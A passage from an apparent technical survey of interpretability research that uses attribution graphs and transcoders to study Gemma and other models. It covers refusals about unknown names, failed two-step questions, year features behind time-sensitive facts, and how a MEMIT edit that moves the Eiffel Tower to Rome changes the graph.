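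Recognizing familiar names helps a base model predict the next word. Connecting unfamiliar names to refusals helps much less, because in ordinary text "plays the sport of" is rarely followed by an admission that the writer doesn't know. The steering results fit this explanation, since features from the base model controlled refusals in the chat version. Google's chat training probably used features that already existed. The base model may still have some features for uncertainty, because people sometimes write that they don't know something.

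Tracing the chat version of Gemma 2 2B is one way to look for the other half. *CodeCircuit* (2026) traced it with circuit-tracer and Gemma Scope transcoders, though to predict whether generated code was correct. But Gemma Scope's autoencoders for this size were trained on the base model, and if the transcoders were too, they could miss the refusal step. Anthropic found very few features for refusing harmful requests when it trained its auxiliary networks only on ordinary text. If "can't answer" features were missing in the same way, their effect would end up in the error nodes.

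Gemma 3 is a better choice. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) has already used the newer Gemma Scope 2 transcoders to trace the 1B and 4B chat versions, and Google's *Gemma Scope* page lists refusals among the behaviours they can help explain. A researcher could ask the 4B model about Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin and trace the first token of each reply. If Gemma works like Haiku, the features that make it refuse to answer about Batkin should be weak or inactive for Jordan, and boosting the known-name features should make it guess about Batkin.

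### Failed two-step questions

A model can answer correctly that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, yet fail to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. So the first check is to ask for each fact separately. If the model gets one of them wrong, that may fully explain the failure.

If the model gets both right, the wrong answer is a clue to what failed. When researchers suppressed different parts of the Dallas circuit in Gemma, the model made different mistakes. The first two rows of this table come from those tests, and the third is an inference.

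| Wrong answer | Likely fault | What to look for in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | The model found the state but didn't give its capital | Weak or missing "capital" features |
| Albany | The model gave a capital but lost track of the state | Weak or missing Texas features |
| Houston | The model stayed within Texas but chose the wrong city | A strong shortcut from Dallas, or weak "capital" features |

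A model may also fail a two-step question because it finishes the first step too late, when the remaining layers no longer contain the knowledge needed for the second. Biran and colleagues proposed this explanation in *Hopping Too Late* (2024), before attribution graphs existed. They studied questions such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?", which require the model to identify John Lennon first. The model typically did this in the early layers and found his spouse in later ones.

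To test this, they copied the model's internal state from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gave the model more layers to finish. In the most favourable setting, this could correct more than half of the wrong answers. This measure is generous because it counts a question as corrected if any one of many possible copies works. In an attribution graph, the same problem would appear as an intermediate fact that first shows up unusually late. Gemma's first Texas feature on the Dallas prompt is in layer 4 of 26. If a feature for the US state first appeared in layer 20 on a prompt that Gemma got wrong, the delay would be a plausible cause.

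### Tracing the difference between two answers

An ordinary graph of a wrong answer includes everything that raised its logit, and much of that may have raised the right answer's logit just as much. Features that promote city names, for example, raise the logits of both Houston and Austin. To find out why one scored higher than the other, a user can trace the difference between their logits, which Hanna and colleagues' circuit-tracer supports.

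With attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed, each logit is a sum of direct contributions plus a constant. Call the wrong answer W and the right answer R. A feature s with activation a_s and decoder vector d_s contributes

c_s = a_s · d_sᵀ J (u_W − u_R)

to the difference. J again collects the fixed routes through the model, and u_W and u_R are the vectors that the model uses to calculate the two logits. A positive contribution favours the wrong answer, a negative one favours the right answer, and anything that raises both equally cancels out.

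In this invented example, a model answers "Houston" to the Dallas question. The table gives each group's direct contribution to the two logits.

| Source | Houston | Austin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| City-name features | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Texas features | 1.5 | 1.8 | −0.3 |
| "Capital" features | 0.2 | 1.2 | −1.0 |
| Direct path from Dallas | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Error nodes | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
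| Total | 7.3 | 6.9 | 0.4 |

Houston's logit lead of 0.4 makes it about 1.5 times as likely as Austin. The city-name features contribute the most to both logits and would be the most prominent features in an ordinary graph, but they have no effect on the choice between them. The Texas features show that the intermediate fact is present. The mistake comes from a strong shortcut that the "capital" features are too weak to overcome.

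The user can test this by doubling the "capital" features. If effects stay proportional, Austin gains another 1.0 relative to Houston and ends up 0.6 ahead. Doubling a feature is a much milder intervention than the ones in the Dallas swap, so success would be more convincing.

Influence scores ignore the signs of edge weights, so this analysis requires following the signed weights back from the output to earlier features.

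Gemma answers the published Dallas question correctly, but the results are still a real case to practise on. Based on its output probabilities, the logit of "Austin" is about 2.4 higher than that of "Texas" and 2.5 higher than that of "Fort", which is probably the start of "Fort Worth". If the supernode labels are right, the "capital" features should account for much of both differences. The Texas features should matter less for the difference between "Austin" and "Fort", since both cities are in Texas. Tracing the two differences would test these predictions.

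### Looking for a missing step

A missing intermediate fact is easiest to spot by comparing the failed prompt with a similar one that works. If Gemma answered correctly for Dallas but not for Lubbock, another city in Texas, the user would take the Texas features from the Dallas graph and check their activations at the last token of "Lubbock". Code is better for this check than the pruned graph, because pruning may have removed a feature that was active but had little influence.

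If the Texas features are inactive, the user can set them to their values from the Dallas prompt. An answer of "Austin" would then be good evidence that the inactive features caused the error, particularly if setting another state's features didn't have the same effect. If the Texas features are already active, the error probably occurs later, in the step from the state to its capital or in a competing shortcut.

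When error nodes contribute most of the difference between the two logits, the fault could be in a part of the computation that the transcoders failed to capture. A Texas feature that seems to be missing is then only weak evidence that the model didn't represent Texas. Tracing the prompt again with Gemma's other transcoders may help.

### Why the model didn't give the other answer

In the joint report of August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues describe a more basic obstacle. An attribution graph explains why a model gave one response, but not why it didn't give another. They list as an open problem how to find the suppressive edges that prevented the other response.

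The difficulty comes from leaving inactive features out of the graph. In an invented example, a "can't answer" feature receives +3 from the chat format, +1 from the tokens of a name and −5 from a known-name feature. The total is −1, which the transcoder turns into zero. Because the feature is then inactive, the graph omits it and its three inputs, including the −5 that stopped the model from declining. A user would see how the model reached "basketball" but not what suppressed the refusal.

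Anthropic got around this by using two prompts. The researchers used the Batkin question to identify the "can't answer" features, then traced the inputs to those features on the Jordan question, where the features had lost most of their effect. The Lubbock test could use the same method. If a Texas feature is inactive, tracing its inputs might show that another feature suppressed it or that it never received enough positive input.

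Tracing a logit difference solves only part of the problem. The trace includes features that directly lower the right answer's logit, because the user chose that token as a target. But if something suppresses the Texas features earlier, the trace doesn't show their missing contribution to "Austin". Comparing it with a trace of a similar prompt on which that step works can help the user find the missing contribution.

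## Out-of-date facts: features for years in Gemma, Llama and Qwen

A model can give an answer that used to be right, such as the name of last year's winner of an award. It has learned a true fact but applied it to the wrong year. Anthropic's papers on Claude didn't cover how a model handles facts that change, so there is no Haiku result to replicate. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (Govindan, Pagnucco and Song, 2026) studies this in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 4B, using PLTs for all three.

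### Why a model gives an old answer

Training text comes from many years, and most sentences give no sign of when they stop being true. In text from 2010 the US president is Barack Obama, and in text from 2018 it is Donald Trump. Both names fit a question about "the current president", so the model may give whichever one its training data made more likely.

In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) measured the effect with TAQA, a set of about 20,000 questions whose answers change often. Llama 2's training data ran to September 2022, but its answers matched the facts of 2019 best. The model must already have learned many of the newer answers, because training it further on 2022 answers to some of the questions raised its 2022 score on other questions by up to 62%, although the questions didn't mention a year.

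Naming a year in the question is a simpler remedy, and researchers can trace how the model uses that year. Govindan and colleagues built ChronosAlign, a dataset of about 26,000 questions from Wikidata and Wikipedia with answers for 2010 to 2025. Their main experiments cover 2020 to 2024. Each question has three versions. The dated version reads "In 2024, who won the MTV Europe Music Award for Best Video?" The relative version replaces the year with "recently", and the undated version doesn't mention time.

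### Intersecting graphs from many prompts

A graph of one dated question mixes features for the year with features for music and awards. To separate them, Govindan and colleagues traced many questions and looked for features that the graphs share. They sampled up to 20 questions from each of three subjects (sport, politics and culture), all of which the model had answered with high confidence. They limited each graph to about 17,000 nodes by influence and then kept only the nodes at the position of the date. If N_i is the set of nodes left in graph i, the two sets of interest are

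C_y = ⋂ N_i, over the graphs whose question names year y

C_t = ⋂ N_i, over all graphs

A feature in C_y appears in every graph for that year, and a feature in C_t appears in every graph for every year. Each C_y therefore includes everything in C_t. The formula doesn't guarantee that C_y features are active for only one year, although the researchers describe them that way. Isolating the features for 2020 takes a further step, such as removing any that also appear in the sets for other years.

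The method can miss useful features because it requires a feature to appear in every graph. Suppose a feature has a 95% chance of passing the influence cutoff in any one graph, independently of the others. Its chance of appearing in all of 20 graphs is about 36%, and in all of 60 graphs it is under 5%. The method therefore finds more features when there are fewer graphs to intersect.

This may explain part of a trend the researchers point out. Gemma has more year features in layers 8 to 14 for years near or past the end of its training data, and the total also rises, from 44 features for 2022 to 106 for 2024. But Gemma can probably confidently answer fewer questions about 2024, which would leave fewer graphs for that year.

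### Three kinds of feature

The researchers sorted Gemma's features into three kinds. L7F6200 means feature 6200 in layer 7.

| Kind | Layers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Common to all years | 4 to 7 | L4F9816: "years starting with the number 20" |
| Specific to a year | 4 and later | Features active for 2020 but not 2024 |
| Tied to events of a period | 4 and later | L7F6200: "coronavirus pandemic" |

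The event features, a subset of the year-specific ones, are the most surprising result. A feature for the names of politicians and celebrities appears in layer 4, alongside features for four-digit numbers. Govindan and colleagues had expected the early layers to treat a date as a number and the later layers to add its meaning. They conclude that the model processes these aspects of a date in parallel.

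The date comes first in the prompt, so the event features at the date can't depend on the question. If L7F6200 is active there, it is equally active whether the question is about a music award or hospitals. It reflects what the model associates with the year, which may or may not help it answer.

The labels are also uncertain. For example, L14F13483, one of Gemma's strongest period features, has a label about the stock market and economic indicators. To test such features without labels, the researchers asked Google's Gemini 3 for people, places and events typical of each year from 2015 to 2024, then measured each feature's average activation on the names. Gemma's event features responded most strongly to one or two years and not at all to undated text. An earlier forum post, *calendar feature geometry in gpt 2 layer 8 residual stream*, similarly compared GPT-2's year features with other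 features that a person could match to a period.

The Gemini test doesn't show how strong each feature's preference is. The researchers rescaled the activations so that each feature's lowest activation across the years is 0 and its highest is 1, which makes a slight preference look the same as a strong one.

### Suppressing the common features

To find out whether Gemma needs the 31 features common to all years, Govindan and colleagues changed each feature's activation from n to

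m · (a + n)

with a = 1 and m = −2. An activation of 3 becomes −8, and an inactive feature goes from 0 to −2. They did this at every token except the last two. The intervention therefore pushes all 31 features to negative values even at words that have nothing to do with dates. As a control, the researchers suppressed 31 arbitrarily chosen features.

They tested both interventions on 100 questions that they hadn't used to build the graphs. The table gives two measures for the dated version. F1 is the word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer, from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). The preference is the probability of the relative version's answer minus that of the dated version's, so a negative number means the model favours the dated answer.

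| Year | F1, normal | F1, common features suppressed | F1, random features suppressed | Preference, normal | Preference, common suppressed | Preference, random suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.908 | 0.381 | 0.736 | −0.052 | 0.035 | −0.048 |
| 2021 | 0.914 | 0.379 | 0.828 | −0.062 | 0.053 | −0.059 |
| 2022 | 0.917 | 0.302 | 0.813 | −0.051 | 0.045 | −0.047 |
| 2023 | 0.925 | 0.357 | 0.803 | −0.072 | 0.042 | −0.059 |
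| 2024 | 0.903 | 0.493 | 0.779 | −0.012 | 0.012 | −0.006 |

Suppressing the common features reverses the preference for the dated answer in all five years, while suppressing random features as a control never does. This is good evidence that the common features carry information about the date. The drop in F1 is less specific to these features, because suppressing random features also lowers F1 by about 0.09 to 0.17. For 2020, the drop from random features is a third of the drop from the common features.

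The sign reverses for 2020 because the probability of the dated answer falls by more (0.151) than that of the relative answer (0.064). Since both fall, Gemma isn't switching to the answer it would give for "recently". F1 also ends up below the 0.514 that Gemma normally scores on the relative version. Answers from other years become more likely instead.

Suppressing only the five features that contributed most brought the preference close to zero and kept F1 between 0.56 and 0.67. Suppressing Gemma's event features from layer 12 upwards reversed the preference in four of the five years and lowered F1 less than suppressing the 31 common features did.

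The features that seem common to all years may be common only to the 2020s. Gemma reads numbers one digit at a time, so the years from 2020 to 2024 differ only in the last digit. Because the date opens the question, features at the earlier digits have the same activations in every prompt. The results on TAQA, which includes older years, fit this explanation. The same intervention shifted the preference by 0.073 to 0.113 for 2020 to 2022, but only by 0.046 for 2004 and 0.032 for 2015. Govindan and colleagues also suspect that the features cover a limited period.

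### Steering towards a year

If the year-specific features determine which answer Gemma retrieves, amplifying those for 2020 should make it answer a question about who "recently" won as if the question had said 2020. The researchers tried this with about 40 features per year, changing each activation from n to 5(1 + n). The goal was to match the F1 that Gemma scores when the question names the year.

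| Year | F1 before | F1 after | Target F1 | Preference before | Preference after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.071 | 0.177 | 0.351 | 0.063 | −0.030 |
| 2021 | 0.085 | 0.157 | 0.370 | 0.073 | 0.002 |
| 2022 | 0.020 | 0.151 | 0.416 | 0.069 | 0.013 |
| 2023 | 0.046 | 0.209 | 0.320 | 0.068 | −0.068 |
| 2024 | 0.081 | 0.093 | 0.148 | 0.041 | 0.041 |

For 2020, steering closed a little over a third of the gap to the target, but for 2024 it had no effect on the preference. The targets are far below the scores of about 0.9 in the previous test, which suggests the two tests used different questions.

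In the main text, Govindan and colleagues write that steering shifted probabilities by 0.002 to 0.011, but in their table the preference shifts by 0 to 0.136. The stated range is closer to their results for Qwen. An appendix table for Gemma also lists a preference of −0.044 after steering towards 2024, while the main table lists 0.041. The main table covers only layers above 7, so the two figures may come from different settings, or one may be a mistake.

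The researchers suggest three reasons for the weak effect. They amplified the features at almost every token, which may have muddled the model's representation of the date. They also left the word "recently" in the question, where it competes with the added year. Finally, the intervention changes how the model represents the date but not how attention uses it. The graphs can't show how attention uses the date because they freeze attention patterns.

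Another possible reason is that a year's effect depends on the subject of the question. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. They copied the model's internal state at the end of the subject's name from a prompt with one year into the same prompt with another year. This raised the logit of the first year's answer and lowered that of the second. Adding a general year vector estimated from other subjects had at most about a quarter of the effect. Amplifying the same 40 features for every question may fail for the same reason.

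Niwa and colleagues found a second route, in which the last position reads the year directly and MLPs in the upper layers turn it into a preference for one answer. The route through the subject accounted for 64 to 75% of the two routes' combined effect for political offices, but only 20 to 46% for sports teams. Govindan and colleagues kept only features at the date, so their sets leave out those at the subject and the last position. They may have found how Gemma represents a year but not where it uses the year to choose an answer.

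The word "recently" raises a further problem, because a model may not have a single notion of the present. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, gave models prompts of the form "In [year] there" and looked for the first year for which "is", "are" or "will" became more likely than "was" or "were". For Llama 3.2 1B this was 2022, although its training data ran to December 2023. Telling chat models that it was a different year changed the year they stated in 94.6% of cases, but changed the year implied by their verbs in only 1.7%. Amplifying year features might likewise change one notion of the present but not another.

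Steering by year can work better than this. In *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering* (2025), Govindan and colleagues had already adjusted the residual stream in the lower layers of Llama 2 models and got results similar to those of fine-tuning. The models are different, but the contrast suggests that 40 transcoder features capture only part of the date information in the residual stream.

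The researchers built the graphs behind these features from questions that included dates and that the models answered confidently, so none of the graphs traces an outdated answer. A more direct test would use a question about who "recently" won something, to which Gemma gives an earlier winner, and trace the logit difference between that name and the current winner's. The graph would show whether year features favour the old name or whether the model has a stronger association with it.

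### How Llama and Qwen compare

Govindan and colleagues report similar patterns in Llama and Qwen, but their controls give much weaker support for this than in Gemma. The F1 scores in the table are for 2020.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement score | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| F1, normal | 0.908 | 0.988 | 0.896 |
| F1, common features suppressed | 0.381 | 0.496 | 0.404 |
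| F1, random features suppressed | 0.736 | 0.003 | 0.475 |
| Years in which the preference reversed | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| The same, with random features | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

In Llama, suppressing random features eliminated almost all correct answers, while suppressing the common features, which were supposed to be important, left F1 at about half its normal level. The settings for Llama leave inactive features at zero, so the random set must have included active features that the model needs for almost any answer. This control therefore can't show what is special about the common features. A better one would match the random features to the common ones by layer and usual activation.

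In Qwen, suppressing the random features did almost as much harm as suppressing the common ones, and slightly more for 2022. Suppressing the common features also damaged unrelated abilities. Qwen's F1 on a set of maths word problems fell from 0.515 to 0.310, while Gemma's and Llama's didn't fall. Qwen's TAQA table repeats Gemma's numbers exactly, so the paper has no separate result for Qwen on TAQA.

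Steering hardly changed the relative likelihood of the two answers in Qwen. In Llama, it made the dated answer more likely relative to the other for four of the five years, but F1 fell below its starting value every time.

A different method also gave clearer results in Gemma. *Does Time Have Its Place?* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) identified attention heads in three other models that matter mainly for facts tied to a date. Switching them off lowered scores on those facts by about 3 to 9 points and on other facts by very little. When Govindan and colleagues repeated the search, they found such heads in layers 0, 2 and 7 of Gemma 2 2B, but no apparent ones in Llama 3.2 1B or Qwen3 4B.

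Event features are weaker in Llama than in Gemma. In Llama, their activations fluctuate from year to year instead of peaking around one period. The researchers suggest that Llama may represent time less clearly or that its transcoders may have missed the relevant features.

Qwen has features for particular periods, but the strongest have negative edge weights where Gemma's are positive, and are most active on undated text. Govindan and colleagues propose that Gemma builds up a date by adding the right period, while Qwen starts with all periods and subtracts the wrong ones. Suppressing three of these Qwen features reduced the preference for the dated answer in every year and did less damage than suppressing the common features, so they seem to affect how Qwen uses dates.

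The idea that the two models work in opposite ways is harder to establish. More than half of the influence in Qwen's graphs comes from error nodes, and its transcoders come from a different training run than Gemma's. Two sets of transcoders could represent the same computation differently, one with a feature for 2023 and the other with a feature for every year except 2023. Tracing the same Qwen questions with a second, independently trained set of transcoders would show whether the negative features come from the model or from the first set.

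## An edited fact: moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome in Gemma 2 2B

Knowledge editing corrects an out-of-date fact by changing a small part of a model's weights instead of retraining it. It can also help find the features behind a fact. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edit one fact in Gemma 2 2B, trace the same prompt before and after the edit, and look for features that are active in only one of the two graphs. Their main example moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. Features that disappear after the edit should be ones that helped produce "Paris", and new features should help produce "Rome".

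An edit leaves the prompt unchanged. When researchers instead compare two prompts, such as the ones about Dallas and Oakland, some features differ only because they respond to different words.

### How MEMIT changes one fact

The editing method, MEMIT, builds on an earlier one, ROME. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, added noise to a subject's name so that GPT-2 XL could no longer recall a fact about it. They then restored the model's internal states one at a time to see which brought the answer back. The states that helped most, apart from those just before the answer, were in the middle layers at the last token of the name, and their effect came mainly from the MLPs. ROME therefore changes a fact by editing one MLP in that range.

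Both methods treat an MLP's second weight matrix, W, as a memory. The subject's last token produces a vector k inside the MLP, and Wk is what the MLP adds to the residual stream, including information about the subject. To edit a fact, MEMIT first uses gradient descent to find a residual stream vector z that would make the model answer "Rome". It then changes W in several layers so that together they move the residual stream to z. For one fact, the change in layer ℓ is

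Δ_ℓ = r_ℓ kᵀ (C + k kᵀ)^-1

where r_ℓ is the layer's share of the required movement. The matrix C summarises the vectors that ordinary text produces at the same point, and including it limits the effect on other subjects. Friedman and Song edit layers 3 to 10, so layer 3 covers an eighth of the distance to z, layer 4 a seventh of what remains, and so on until layer 10 covers the rest.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) used MEMIT to insert 10,000 false facts into GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The new answer became more likely than the true one for 98.9% of the facts, and for 88.6% of reworded prompts. The facts came from CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records that the ROME paper introduced. Each record pairs a true fact with a false alternative and includes neighbourhood prompts, which are about other subjects for which the old answer is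 still correct. For example, after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model should still place the Louvre in Paris.

### From two graphs to a short list

Circuit-Diff has five steps. A node here is one feature at one token position.

1. Edit the fact with MEMIT.
2. Trace the prompt in the original and the edited model, using the same CLT with 426,000 features for both, and calculate how much each node changed.
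3. Separate the nodes that increased from those that decreased, and mark the ones that appeared or disappeared completely.
4. Remove nodes whose activation changed no more than it might through general disturbance from the edit.
5. Rank the remaining nodes on each side.

The measure of change in step 2 is

δ = (a_after − a_before) / max(a_after, a_before)

where the two values of a are the node's activations before and after the edit. A node that falls from 4 to 2 has a δ of −0.5. A node has appeared if δ is 1 and disappeared if δ is −1.

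δ ignores the size of the activation, so a node that goes from 0 to 6 has a δ of 1, and so does one that goes from 0 to 0.01. The definition allows a minimum denominator to prevent this, but Friedman and Song set it to zero and rely on step 4 instead. In that step, they run the neighbourhood prompts through both models and record how much each node's activation changes. The edit should not affect the facts in these prompts, so they use the 99th percentile of the changes as the noise floor. A node on the edited prompt passes only if its activation changes by more than this.

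The table shows the effect over 500 CounterFact edits. The gained side gives shares of the nodes in the edited model's graph, and the lost side gives shares of the nodes in the original graph.

| | Gained side | Lost side |
|---|---|---|
| Increased or decreased | 96.2% | 48.2% |
| Appeared or disappeared | 94.4% | 27.2% |
| Changed by more than the noise floor | 14.0% | 3.2% |

Without the floor, a user would have to treat nearly the whole second graph as evidence about Rome. Nodes present in both graphs make up 72.8% of the first graph and 5.6% of the second, so if these figures describe a typical edit, the second has about 13 times as many nodes. Changing one fact is unlikely to require that many new concepts, so most of the extra nodes are probably weak reactions to an internal state absent from the CLT's training data.

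The floor is the same for all features, which disadvantages those with low typical activations. Friedman and Song haven't systematically tested other percentiles.

Step 5 multiplies the size of δ by the change in the node's influence, measured on "Paris" in the first graph and on "Rome" in the second. A feature that promotes cities in general influences both answers about equally, so it ranks low. A node that appears only in the second graph had no influence in the first, so its score is its influence on "Rome". In practice, the ranking is therefore close to an ordinary influence ranking that leaves out the nodes the two graphs share.

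### What disappears with Paris and appears with Rome

The prompt about the tower ends with "is located in the city of", and after the edit Gemma's most likely answer was "Rome". The nodes that disappeared are mostly at the last position in layers 15 to 25, where the model prepares its answer, and at the words "in the". Some of the nodes that appeared are at the last token of the tower's name in layers 7 to 10, within the range that MEMIT edited, and the rest are at the last position in the late layers.

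The table shows some of the top 15 features on each side. The descriptions come from the example texts and promoted tokens published with the CLT.

| Side | Rank | Feature | Typical text or promoted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disappeared | 1 | L18F7269 | The Grand Palais in Paris |
| Disappeared | 2 | L20F9908 | The Louvre in Paris |
| Disappeared | 5 | L19F472 | The events of 1789; "department" |
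| Disappeared | 14 | L19F12469 | "Havre", "Lyons" |
| Appeared | 1 | L20F4888 | Places in Italy |
| Appeared | 3 | L19F4224 | "Caesar", "legion" |
| Appeared | 4 | L17F13216 | "Italy", "Italians" |
| Appeared | 5 | L20F7760 | Romulus and Remus; "Eternal" |
| Appeared | 13 | L22F4296 | Rival popes in Rome and Avignon |

L17F13216 is active at the tower's name, before the part of the prompt about location. The edit has therefore changed how Gemma represents the tower itself, as expected from MEMIT's design.

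The features for Caesar and the popes matter because they go beyond "say Rome" features, which a user can already find in an ordinary graph by looking at what connects directly to the answer. Friedman and Song argue that the comparison finds the knowledge surrounding the old and new answers, including history, geography and religion. By a rough count, ten of the 15 features on each side have a clear connection to France or Italy. Most of the others have no obvious connection. One that disappeared, for instance, has example text about the island of Java.

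Some of the feature labels are uncertain. Friedman and Song describe L19F472 as a French Revolution feature, but it promotes "department" and "departments", so it may instead represent the administrative districts that France created at that time. They describe L20F7760 as a Roman mythology feature, but the example text in their appendix is about a village in Tuscany. Both features still fit the broader claim, since neither detects the name of a city.

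It's harder to say what these features do. Features for Caesar, the popes and Romulus may represent Rome only as a group, like the "Texas" features in Haiku. If so, their presence doesn't mean that Gemma now connects the Eiffel Tower with Roman history.

Tests of edited models suggest that the connection is shallow. *But is it really in Rome?*, a forum post about ROME, describes the same Eiffel Tower edit in GPT-2. The model put the tower in Rome when the prompt named it, but still mentioned the Colosseum in response to prompts about Rome and the tower in response to prompts about Paris. Edited models also do poorly on questions that use the new fact as one step. In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) applied 120 MEMIT edits to Llama 2 7B. Of these, 98% succeeded, but accuracy on two kinds of multi-step question was only 18% and 3%. In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues attribute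 such failures to editing only one or a few layers, which leaves the new fact poorly integrated into the circuits for multi-step reasoning.

Circuit-Diff could help investigate this in Gemma. After the edit, a researcher could ask which country contains the Eiffel Tower and trace the answer. If Gemma still output "France" while the Italian features were active at the tower's name, the failure would be in how later layers use those features.

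Friedman and Song show two other edits, which changed nodes at similar positions and layers. When they changed the religion associated with the Taj Mahal from Islam to Christianity, a feature that promotes "Shah" and "Allah" disappeared and one that promotes "Protestant" and "churches" appeared. When they changed the developer of the Pentium II from Intel to Microsoft, one of the new features promotes "Windows" and "Microsoft". A feature that promotes both "Intel" and "Microsoft" disappeared, even though Microsoft was the new answer. They don't report how many of their other edits produced similarly readable lists.

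### Features that mark the edit itself

The second-ranked feature to appear in the Rome example, L7F12622, has no clear meaning. It was among the top 15 on one side or the other in 12 of the 25 edits that Friedman and Song examined this way. L25F9787 recurred in 11 edits and L5F8658 in five, and neither has an interpretable pattern. L7F12622 and L5F8658 are at the subject's name in the layers that MEMIT edits, so they probably respond to the edit rather than to the fact.

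This fits earlier evidence that edits to different facts share a mechanism. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, trained a single mask that removes a fixed set of entries from an edited weight matrix. In three other models, the mask made the original answer again more likely than the edited one for 68 to 82% of facts not used to train it. If MEMIT edits in Gemma also share a mechanism, some of the same features should react to each edit.

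The Circuit-Diff software reports how often each feature recurs so that users can discount the ones that mark the edit, but the count alone isn't enough to identify them. L18F7269, the top feature to disappear with Paris, recurs in four edits, only one fewer than L5F8658. All four of its edits involve French facts, while the five for L5F8658 have no common subject.

### Whether the selected features cause the answers

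To test the features, Friedman and Song changed them in the unedited model. If the features that appeared produce "Rome", activating them should raise the "Rome" logit. If the features that disappeared produce "Paris", suppressing them should lower the "Paris" logit. Changing single features had little effect, so the main test changed the top 5% of each group at once, for 24 CounterFact edits.

For comparison, they took the same number of features from an ordinary influence ranking of the whole graph, using the edited model's graph for the new answer and the original model's graph for the old one. The table gives the change in the answer's centred logit, which is its logit minus the average logit over the whole vocabulary.

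| Test | Noise floor | Circuit-Diff | Influence ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the new answer | No | 9.98 | 5.90 |
| Raise the new answer | Yes | 8.16 | 4.94 |
| Lower the old answer | No | −42.4 | −41.3 |
| Lower the old answer | Yes | −24.8 | −35.3 |

Circuit-Diff did clearly better at raising the new answer. A further comparison without the noise floor covered 12 of the edits, and Circuit-Diff beat the influence ranking on nine to 11 of them, depending on how many features were changed. One likely reason is that the influence ranking includes many features already active in the original model, such as those for cities in general. Activating a feature that is normally off leaves more room for an effect.

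For the old answer, Circuit-Diff had almost no advantage without the floor and did worse with it. This result matters more to anyone who wants to know how Gemma recalls true facts, because the features behind "Paris" belong to the model as Google trained it, whereas those behind "Rome" help to produce an answer inserted by the edit. To find the features behind "Paris", a user could skip the edit and rank an ordinary graph by influence.

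How edits work may explain the weak result. Holmov and colleagues found that edits suppress the old fact, but the MLPs still encode it. If the same is true in Gemma, some features that help produce "Paris" stay active after the edit, so they aren't counted as having disappeared.

The numbers also need some caution because Friedman and Song tried multipliers of up to 8 for the new answer and down to −8 for the old one, and report the best setting for each set of features. Falls of more than 40 for "Paris" are far larger than a change of answer normally requires, although other city names may have fallen too. As with the Dallas swap, interventions this strong don't show how much the features matter in normal use.

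### A transcoder trained on a different model

The main objection is that Friedman and Song trace the edited model with a CLT trained to imitate the original Gemma, which has different MLPs. In 20 trials with one edit each, the replacement score typically fell by about 0.3 on the edited prompt, while the completeness score fell by only about 0.06. Neither score changed much on neighbourhood prompts, so the problem is limited to the edited fact, but the method is supposed to explain that fact. In the Rome example, the edited model's graph has a replacement score of 0.49, so about half of the influence on "Rome" traces back to error nodes.

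In layer 3, the first edited layer, MEMIT changes the MLP's output but not its input. The CLT features there therefore have the same activations as before, and the graph assigns the whole change in output to an error node. Features in later layers can respond to the change, but each later edited MLP, up to layer 10, adds another change that the CLT didn't learn to reproduce. The graph can show how Gemma gets from an altered representation of the tower to "Rome", but the edited step, from the tower's name to its new location, is largely hidden in the error nodes.

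The graphs may miss a second part of the mechanism because they hold attention patterns fixed. Holmov and colleagues found that later layers attend too strongly to the edited signal, and that their mask reverses edits by removing this effect. Cao and colleagues likewise found that attention in the middle and late layers contributes most to the new answer. Each of the two Gemma graphs uses the attention patterns from its own run, so comparing them can capture the effects of a shift in attention but not explain the shift.

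Friedman and Song tried to repair the CLT by training it further on the edited model, using Wikipedia text. This hardly improved the replacement score, but it was a weak test, because one edit has so little effect on general text that the CLT met the stopping criterion at the first check, after 100 training steps. Text about the edited subject would leave more error for training to correct. However, further training could change what the features represent, so the published example texts might no longer describe them. The score fell further with more edits, from 0.47 with one edited fact to 0.36 with ten.

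An unedited control would help show which features to trust. A researcher could trace a prompt about the Colosseum in the original Gemma, the model the CLT was trained on, and check whether the features for Caesar, the popes and Italian places are active there too. Those that are would probably be part of Gemma's normal way of recalling "Rome". Any that appear only after an edit are more likely to be side effects of the edit or of the mismatched CLT.

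## Labelling the features in a graph automatically

Circuit-Diff narrows down which features to read, but someone still has to work out what they represent. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, say that Gemma 2 2B's graph of a short factual prompt has 600 to 5,000 CLT features. They also quote an estimate that an experienced person needs about two hours to read one graph. At that rate, reading one graph for each of the 50 US state capitals would take about 100 hours.

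The result also depends on who reads the graph and when. In their first paper on Llama's neurons, Arora and colleagues sorted the Texas circuit into six groups by hand. Their later paper, *ADAG*, lists eight hand-made groups for the same circuit, including "location" and "say a location". Nobody appears to have measured how closely two people agree when they read the same graph.

### Probe prompting on the Dallas graph

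Birardi and Paulo's method, probe prompting, groups features by how they respond to a few short test sentences. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", it works as follows:

1. A language model lists the main concepts, such as Dallas, Texas and "capital".
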